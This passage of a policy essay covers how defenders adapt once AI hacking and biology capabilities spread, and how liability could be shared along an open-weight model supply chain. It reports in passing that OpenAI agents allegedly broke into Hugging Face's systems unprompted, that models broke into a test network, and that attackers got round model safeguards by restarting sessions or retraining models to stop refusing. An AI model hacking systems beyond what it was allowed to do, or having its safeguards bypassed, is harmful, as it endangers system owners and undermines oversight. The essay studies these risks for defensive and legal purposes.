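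All three camps see some value in delay, but they disagree about how much restriction a few extra months can justify. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution but gives governments time to build resilience. Toner supports short delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that tests before release, done well, could give defenders more time. For hacking, the record so far supports Toner and, for the most part, Kapoor and Narayanan, because chip controls have not kept Chinese open-weight models more than a few months behind. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case in biology, where one successful attack could kill millions.

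### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what defenders can do once a capability is common. It traces harm through five stages: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Most AI policy acts on the first two stages. The paper concentrates on the last three, where society can reduce the harm without changing what AI can do or who has it.

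Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The criminal hopes to steal secret designs and sell them to a foreign state.

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer could let only a few employees open the secret files, and only with a colleague's approval.
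- Remedy limits the damage after a theft. The manufacturer could have kept false documents among the real ones, so that the foreign state cannot trust what it buys.

In the expected-harm formula, avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces their chance of success, and remedy reduces the average damage. None of the three examples depends on catching anyone. Punishment can also help with avoidance, but a criminal who can't find the addresses can't write to them, even if the police could never find the criminal. For attacks on infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest remedies such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid.

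*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and checks whether it works. Recognizing a risk is often easier than acting on it. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI leaves far less time to respond.

### How long software repairs take

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, the software's maker confirms it and writes a fix, and users install the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Installing fixes is still slow, because IT staff often have to test them first, and many require taking a system offline. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched.

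Organisations can be slow to fix even urgent security flaws. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting, and about 8% were still open after a year.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw one month after a new closed model appears, the software's maker takes three months to fix it, and users install the fix at the pace Verizon measured. Half of the affected systems would have the fix about six months after the model appeared. If open-weight models matched the new model in about seven months, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, half of the systems would be fixed by then, but many of the rest would still be vulnerable.

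Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to help find the flaw. Turning that information into a working attack used to take scarce expertise, which gave some protection to users who were slow to update. Anthropic found that its models had largely removed this obstacle. Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows without seeing the source code. According to Axios, it produced its first demonstration against Windows in 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight complete attacks took 5.7 hours.

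Open-weight models can now do similar work cheaply, as Epoch AI found with GLM-5.3 and Firefox in October 2026. Attackers are already quick to exploit newly disclosed flaws. Digital Today reports that they exploited one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours.

Once such models are common, users who take weeks to install a fix are in more danger after it is published than before. The months before then are therefore best spent on changes that make later repairs faster or less urgent. An organisation can turn on automatic updates, disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, and replace equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes. A hospital that spends those months only on clearing its current backlog will install the next batch of fixes just as slowly.

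Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given similar advice. The Record reported that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates that fix newly discovered flaws. The agency wanted them to reduce what they expose to the internet and to be installing fixes within hours by 1 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

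Installing fixes quickly can also cause outages. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes American officials' concern about outages that autumn, which seemed to come partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. An office can usually tolerate an hour's outage after a bad update, but an intensive-care ward or a power station may not, so some of the most important systems will always be among the last to install fixes.

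### Vaccines and DNA orders

Biological defences are mostly slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a fully tested vaccine a record 11 months later. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years, and many take ten or more. After the first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised, much of the world waited another year or longer for doses.

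Even matching the record for developing a vaccine would take longer than a buffer of four to seven months, and defenders cannot prepare a vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet. Toner therefore favours defences that work against many diseases, such as a universal flu vaccine or broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and factories that can quickly switch to a new product. These projects take years, so governments need to start them long before a model can help someone build a virus.

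Toner thinks this buffer has already begun. She cites a safety document for the research tool Deep Research, in which OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Other defences are faster because they act on physical materials, regardless of what information a model gives away. Someone who wants to build a virus may need to buy synthetic DNA. The company that makes it can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. Many companies already do this voluntarily, so making screening compulsory mostly extends an existing practice. American rules that followed President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied to researchers with federal funding, and President Trump ordered a revision of them in May 2025. A rule that covers only some buyers leaves the others free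 to order from a company that doesn't check.

Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to track dangerous materials and to pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. They argue that an attacker needs equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information, so society can intervene at several points.

The table compares the main defences with the lag. The entries for old equipment, DNA screening and protective equipment are rough estimates.

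| Defence | Time needed | Ready within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic browser updates | Days | Yes |
| Urgent fixes across organisations | About two months for the first half | For many systems |
| Replacing equipment that no longer gets fixes | Years | Rarely |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | Months, once a government decides | Possibly |
| Stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment | Months to a year | Partly |
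| A vaccine against a new disease | 11 months at best, usually years | No |

The lag figures come from tests of hacking and general ability, so the lag in dangerous biological skills could be shorter or longer. But it would have to be several times longer to cover the time it usually takes to develop a vaccine. Delaying the publication of a biologically dangerous model by a few months helps mainly if governments use that time for screening, stockpiling and disease monitoring.

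### What Project Glasswing achieved

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that it wanted defenders to benefit first. The launch partners and more than 40 other organisations used the model to search important software for flaws.

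Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. The company said that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and fix flaws, rather than by how fast they could find them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic merged the project with another access programme in October to form a scheme with three tiers.

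Large technology organisations seem to have benefited most. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable search two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than human testers produced.

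Open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers, did much worse. Anthropic publishes a running record of what it has found in these programs, which the security company VulnCheck examined in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 dated from September or later, but the record showed just 15 new fixes in that period.

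The figures come from the public record on 2 November. Two days later, Moonshot ended the head start by publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By then, hardly any of the flaws found in open-source software had a confirmed fix in the public record.

That comparison probably makes the project look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. The number of findings is also higher than the number of real flaws. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check its count against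 the record.

Anthropic's own later figures show a higher rate of confirmed fixes than VulnCheck's count, which gives less than 1%, but the rate is still low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed fixes for 629, or about 12%. The two rates differ largely because the totals include different things. Anthropic also said that it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which again suggests that organisations with money and staff can keep up much better than volunteers.

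The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had fixes, that something about the data looked wrong and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to keep it secret. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the company, which chose the partners itself, used the head start.

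Nobody knows how many attacks Glasswing prevented. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The low number could mean that users installed the fixes in time, that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that nobody noticed the attacks.

The project shows that the delay occurs in checking reports and writing fixes. Another month of secret access would have produced thousands more reports for maintainers who could not deal with the ones they already had. Paying people to check reports and write fixes would probably have protected more users. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, which may put more pressure on maintainers to act but won't give them more staff.

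### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI-assisted cyberattacks increased before Kimi K3.1 Pro became available. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But on 24 November, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

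Many of the attackers used software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences. The software directs a language model through an attack and records what the model has tried. Attackers ran it with cheap open-weight models, or with closed models that they bought access to from illegal resellers. They reportedly used one such program to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The NCSC said that the programs worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from each failure and cost little to run.

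The attacks needed little skill. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The intruder chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how to search for weaknesses. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw. Loui said that many groups were using older models whose safeguards were easy to get round, sometimes just by starting a new session and trying again.

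Other analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly have new software written for each attack. This makes it harder to identify who is responsible, because investigators used to recognise a group by the tools it reused, so good defences matter more.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new. They included forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs, which a person might have overlooked for years but an AI agent can find in minutes. The agency said that organisations could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen by following established good practice. The attacks also set off many alarms because the programs tried every possible way in, although the NCSC warned that future versions might set off fewer.

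This is good evidence for resilience, but it also shows that many organisations had not used their time to take even basic precautions. An earlier NCSC report, from May 2025, predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Organisations had about 16 months to act on this warning before the rise began, so Toner's buffer was much longer than the lag in this case.

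Tighter control of the newest models would have prevented few of these attacks, since the attackers often used older models. Better checks on customers might have stopped some of the illegal resale. As Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, most of the remaining work falls to the organisations that own the vulnerable systems. Many of these are schools, clinics and small councils with no security staff, and preventable attacks can still succeed against those that can't afford good security practice.

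The NCSC's reassurance also applies only to the attacks it had seen by November. A week later it described a significant step up in AI's hacking ability, after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. That network had strong security and no planted flaw, so fixing known weaknesses might not have kept the models out. If open-weight models catch up after the usual delay, an organisation that started in December has one to five months to prepare.

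## Assigning responsibility from developer to user

Some attacks will succeed however well defenders prepare, and somebody has to bear the cost. If the law puts that cost on people who could have prevented the attack, it gives them a reason to prevent future attacks. But when the attacker used an open-weight model, those people may be hard to find or unable to pay.

### One attack, five links

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at breaking into networks. A volunteer retrains the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and shares the result. A cloud company, the host, runs the retrained model and sells access to it. A small security business uses this access to offer a service that tests clients' defences by attacking them. A customer then signs up under a false name, claims to own the network of a hospital group and orders a test. The service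 breaks in, and the customer locks the hospitals out of their records, costing them $100 million. The sum is realistic, since a 2021 ransomware attack cost Ireland's health service more than €100 million.

| Link | What it could have done | Can the hospitals find it? | Can it pay $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model, weaken its hacking skills or keep the weights private | Yes, but it may be abroad | Often |
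| Volunteer | Leave the safeguards in place | Perhaps only a username | Almost never |
| Host | Check its customers and cut off attackers | Usually | If it is a large company |
| Security business | Check that the customer owned the network | Yes | No |
| Customer | Not attack | Perhaps never | Rarely |

The customer deserves most of the blame but is the hardest to trace. The security business could have taken the easiest precaution, which was to ask for proof that the customer owned the network. The developer could have prevented many attacks at once by weakening the model, but that would also have made it less useful to defenders.

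In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the web software project Drupal, argues that everyone from developer to user should answer for the decisions they control. Developers would answer for testing and release, sites that distribute model weights for showing where a file came from, product builders for what their systems may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with American rules on drink-driving. Carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody.

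Buytaert supports open weights, and his principle is convenient for people who publish them. But it sensibly holds the security business responsible for deciding who could launch an attack. It also leaves the developer responsible for the release, the last decision that affected every later user. Its weakness is that the party in control may not have enough money to compensate the victims. If the business controlled the crucial decision but has only $1 million, the hospitals go without most of their compensation.

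### What each link can see

To prevent a harm, a company has to know about the risk as well as control it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. The developer doesn't know how others will use its model, and the businesses that use the model don't know how the developer trained and tested it. A proper risk assessment requires both kinds of knowledge, so often nobody can do one.

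Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about hosted services, where the developer at least knows its own customers. Developers can see less of who uses their models downstream when the weights are open. The developer in the example may never learn that the volunteer exists, let alone the security business.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a business may not know about a risk in the AI it uses. Its suppliers may keep the risk secret for commercial reasons, they may not have noticed it, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated business that uses the AI, but would give its suppliers duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, and a large supplier like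 Microsoft benefits if the main responsibility stays with its customers, although the proposal would also add to suppliers' duties.

Suppliers use contracts to avoid much of this responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues describe how large AI companies offer standard terms that disclaim liability while letting the supplier change or withdraw the service at will. Most customers are too small to negotiate. A court can look past such terms, as the EU's highest court has done in data protection cases. It asks who actually influenced the use of personal data and may find several companies responsible. But someone first has to bring a case and work out who did what. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented few of the relationships between companies in these chains.

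### Gaps that the law can close

Nguyen and colleagues place failures of accountability on a continuum. Existing measures can close the gaps at one end. If nobody at the security business is responsible for checking customers, the business can assign the job to a named person. Gaps in the middle need new rules or different incentives. If the developer, the host and the business all disclaim liability, a legislature can forbid some of the disclaimers, although companies that benefit from them will resist.

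Accountability is impossible in the extreme case where the supposed culprit is an AI agent, because the agent can't experience punishment or remorse. The law can then only make a person or company pay regardless of fault, or restrict the use of such agents.

The far end rules out holding the software itself to account, but every link in the hospital example is a person or a company. The anonymous customer probably belongs in the middle, because a rule requiring identity checks could make some of these customers traceable.

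### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on providers, the companies that develop such a model and place it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and tell businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

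Providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation and the information for businesses. Those based outside the EU also don't need a representative there. To qualify, the provider has to publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model for free. It loses the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk.

The first models that can break into hospital networks would probably exceed the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. Later models could be trained more efficiently and stay below the threshold. The Commission could still designate these models, but it would first have to notice them.

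The volunteer is unlikely to have any duties as a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original model's compute is unknown and the model poses a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains.

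Very little retraining comes close to this limit. Suppose the original model has 100 billion active parameters and took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. The limit is then 4 × 10^24. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, retraining the whole model on 100 million tokens to stop it refusing takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

This is one 200,000th of the original compute. The rule spares many thousands of harmless modifiers from paperwork, but it depends on how much compute a modifier uses, and removing safeguards takes hardly any. Even a modifier who exceeded the limit would have to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's highest court could interpret the Act differently.

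The Centre for Future Generations cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it. It also doubts that developers can rely on licence terms to control how others use their models, since Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence forbade.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission ordered the developer in the example to withdraw its model, law-abiding European hosts would probably stop offering it, but the order would not delete existing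 copies or compensate the hospitals.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

Compensation in the EU depends partly on the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers must pay for harm caused by their defective products even if they were not careless, and software, including AI systems, counts as a product. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, so models released earlier, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, generally remain under the old rules.

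A claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier for complicated products. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably protects the volunteer, but the security business is still liable for a defect in a free component that it builds into a paid service. If the developer gives the weights away but sells hosted access to the same model, a court might treat the free release as part of its business. The rules are too new for courts to have settled this.

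The directive also treats modifiers differently than the AI Act does. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer, and a change can count as substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A business that removed a model's safeguards and sold the modified model could therefore be liable, however little computing power the change took.

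Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the hospital group could not recover its $100 million, but a patient injured by the attack could seek compensation. The patient would have trouble showing that the model was defective, since it did what the attacker wanted. The patient would have a stronger claim against the business that runs the security service. A court could well find that a service which attacks networks without checking who owns them is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If that defect contributed to the injury, the customer's crime would not reduce the business's liability.

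In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue AI companies for carelessness. The hospital group therefore has to rely on national laws, which differ between countries.

### American negligence and product liability

American liability rules come mostly from state courts. To win a negligence claim, the hospitals would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the developer could have foreseen. The developer would reply that a stranger's crime caused the harm. That defence is weaker if the risk of such crimes was the reason the developer had to take care. A developer whose own tests showed that the model could break into networks would find it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted an attack. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could defeat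 much of the hospitals' case.

Courts have disagreed for decades about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in a suit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let the mother pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, which suggests that liability can extend up the supply chain. But the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never issued a final judgment on either point.

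Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from claiming as a defense that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The wording covers a volunteer who modifies a model as well as the company that trained it. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

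A lawsuit over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is an early test of this law. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The group alleges that the company broke California's computer crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, and wants the court to stop OpenAI's AI agents from hacking again, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

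The allegation about knowledge matters because the computer crime law applies to people who act "knowingly". California's ban on blaming the AI does not by itself prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The case is easier than the hospital example in one respect, because OpenAI both developed and ran the model. With an open-weight model, a court would have to divide the blame among several parties.

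### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026 it sent each a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them.

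The FTC is relying on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, a company might break the law by promising safeguards it doesn't have. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. It also expected the government to keep scrutinizing it disproportionately. That worry is reasonable after the order in June that led it to shut off two models.

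The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc adds that the office wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU, and that a decision on formal investigations could be delayed until January.

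The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act's research exemption covers break-ins during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This is the more sensible reading if the Act is meant to cover risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, but the companies can fairly say that the Act is unclear on this point.

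The lawsuit and the Commission's inquiry concern incidents that the companies disclosed themselves, and the FTC started with two of the best-known developers. Both developers have lawyers, known addresses and enough money to pay a fine. Many of the people behind the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 used cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access, and neither agency's inquiry covers them. Enforcement falls on firms that regulators can find, which are not necessarily the ones that do the most harm.

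It may also discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues cite research suggesting that relying heavily on sanctions can deter developers from taking accountability seriously of their own accord, while rewards encourage it. A regulator could reduce this problem by lowering fines for companies that disclose mistakes promptly and completely.

### Negligence or strict liability

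Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test in 1947. If a precaution costs B, and it would prevent a loss of L that otherwise has a probability P, the company is careless to skip the precaution when

B < P × L

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Suppose the security business has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 million loss, and checking who owns each network costs $50,000 a year and halves that chance. The check reduces the expected harm by $500,000 a year, so skipping it is careless. Even with the check, the business still causes expected harm of $500,000 a year. The hospitals bear that cost under a negligence rule, but the business bears it under strict liability.

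This affects whether the business should operate at all. If it makes $300,000 a year after paying for the check, and the service is worth no more to its clients than they pay for it, the service does more harm than good. A negligence rule would let the business continue, while strict liability would lead it to close or find a safer way to work, provided it could pay the damages.

Under strict liability, the hospitals would also not have to identify the missing precaution, which is difficult when each party in the chain knows so little about the others. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has already prompted arguments for strict liability for algorithmic systems.

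Strict liability works less well for developers that give their model weights away. Suppose a release causes $500,000 of expected harm but brings defenders and other users $5 million in benefits. A developer that must pay for all of the harm and collects none of the benefits will not publish, even though the benefits are ten times the harm. Strict liability works better for hosts and businesses that sell AI services, because they can pass its cost on to their customers.

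### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, defends a much broader form of strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, as American courts treat activities such as blasting with explosives.

Ordinary damages can't deter developers from risking a disaster so large that they couldn't pay for it, or one that leaves no court to order payment. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer's conduct also risked such a disaster. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, and a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The disaster accounts for $10 million of expected harm. A court could make the developer bear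 this cost by adding $1 billion to the damages after the smaller accident, since a 1% chance of paying $1 billion is also an expected cost of $10 million.

Weil's proposal gives developers a financial reason to prevent disasters, and regulators don't have to know which precautions work. But courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a small error in that estimate could change the award by billions. The punitive damages in the example are 100 times the ordinary ones, while the US Supreme Court has said that a ratio above nine to one will rarely be constitutional. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the proposal would need a change in the law.

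It also depends on smaller accidents happening first. With hacking they probably would, because attacks are frequent and vary greatly in size. But there might be no smaller accident to serve as a warning before a model helped someone make a pandemic virus.

### Actors who cannot pay

Raising damages doesn't further deter a company that already stands to lose everything it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the security business has only $1 million, it can't pay more than that, even if its customers' attacks cost the hospitals $100 million.

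| | Without the check | With the check | Saving from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the hospitals | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected payment under negligence | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

Under strict liability, the $50,000 check saves society $500,000 but saves the business only $5,000, so the business skips it. A negligence rule doubles the incentive, because a business that makes the check owes nothing, but the incentive is still far too small.

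Under strict liability, the check would pay for itself only if the business had at least $10 million to lose, since half of 1% of $10 million is $50,000. Under negligence, it would need only $5 million. Companies with between $5 million and $10 million to lose may therefore take less care under strict liability than under negligence, even though strict liability gives victims a claim in more cases. Rich companies can deliberately create the same problem by putting a risky service in a subsidiary with few assets.

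As AI capabilities spread, more of the people who hold them will be unable to pay for the damage they can cause.

### Compulsory insurance

The government could require the security business to insure itself against the harm it may cause. For $100 million of cover, an insurer that knew the risk and charged nothing for its own costs would ask for $1 million a year without the check and $500,000 with it. After paying $50,000 for the check, the business would save $450,000. If it couldn't afford the remaining $550,000 for the premium and the check, it would have to close, and the hospitals would be safer. Even if the compulsory cover were only $10 million, the check would reduce the premium by $50,000, just enough to pay for itself.

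This works only if an insurer will sell the policy and can confirm that the business makes the check. Many insurers are reluctant to sell it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" exclusion of AI for several types of policy that protect professionals and company directors.

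Some specialists do sell AI insurance. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and the company Armilla began offering cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025. But these policies mainly cover products that make mistakes, whereas the model in the hospital example worked very well.

Developers' insurance cover is small compared with what they might owe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks. A month earlier, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

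Insurers can handle many separate accidents because only a few policyholders claim in any year. If thousands of businesses use the same AI model and somebody finds a way to abuse it, they may all claim at once. Lloyd's has required insurers in its market to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies since 2023, partly because such attacks could cause losses too large for the market to bear.

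American nuclear reactor owners have to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. In return, the law caps their liability. A similar fund could work for the leading AI developers, because the government knows who they are. Collecting contributions from everyone who modifies an open-weight model would be much harder.

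Compulsory insurance doesn't work for customers who plan crimes under false names. They won't buy a policy, and liability insurance generally doesn't cover deliberate crimes anyway.

### Duties on hosts

The host is easier to find than the customer and often has more money than the security business. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers of AI services do little, if anything, to check who their customers are or what they intend to do, and suggest borrowing the "know your customer" rules that banks follow.

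In the hospital example, however, the host's customer is a genuine security business that would pass an identity check, and the attacker is one of that business's customers. The host would have to require the business to check its own customers, or itself monitor the model's activity closely enough to notice an attack that looks much like a legitimate test. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such measures let a company see only a step or two further along the chain.

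Buytaert's comparison with bars suggests a workable limit on hosts' liability. A host could be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs, such as repeated complaints from victims, but not for every attack it failed to notice. This rule would place little burden on honest hosts, but it would push some attackers towards foreign hosts or their own machines.

### Liability further up the chain

If nobody else can pay, the hospitals will seek payment from the developer. A large developer has the money, and it can take precautions that nobody else in the chain can, such as testing the model before release or weakening its most dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility partly by who can address a risk and who allows harm by failing to act. Their panel of experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility.

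Strict liability for every misuse would block many useful releases, so a negligence rule would be better for publishing most models. The developer would pay if it skipped reasonable tests or ignored alarming results. Strict liability could still apply to businesses that sell hacking services, with insurance so they can pay. The case for holding developers strictly liable is much stronger for models that could help cause a pandemic, though no developer could pay for the worst outcomes.

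Any of these rules would have to work across borders, since Moonshot and other leading open-weight developers are Chinese. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the EU's product liability rules let an injured person claim against its importer or its representative in the EU, but a user can download weights from a developer that has neither. American hospitals could sue Moonshot in American courts, but Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments, so the hospitals would probably have to collect from assets that the company holds outside China.

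## Making conduct visible to outsiders

A court can divide the blame for an attack only after somebody has noticed it and worked out who took part. Outsiders learn much of what they know about AI accidents and misuse from the companies that develop the models, but those companies see very little of how a model is used once people run it on their own machines.

### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with documents that explain how they trained and tested it and which uses they forbid. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about the data and computing power behind their leading model, the model itself, and its use after release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six companies.

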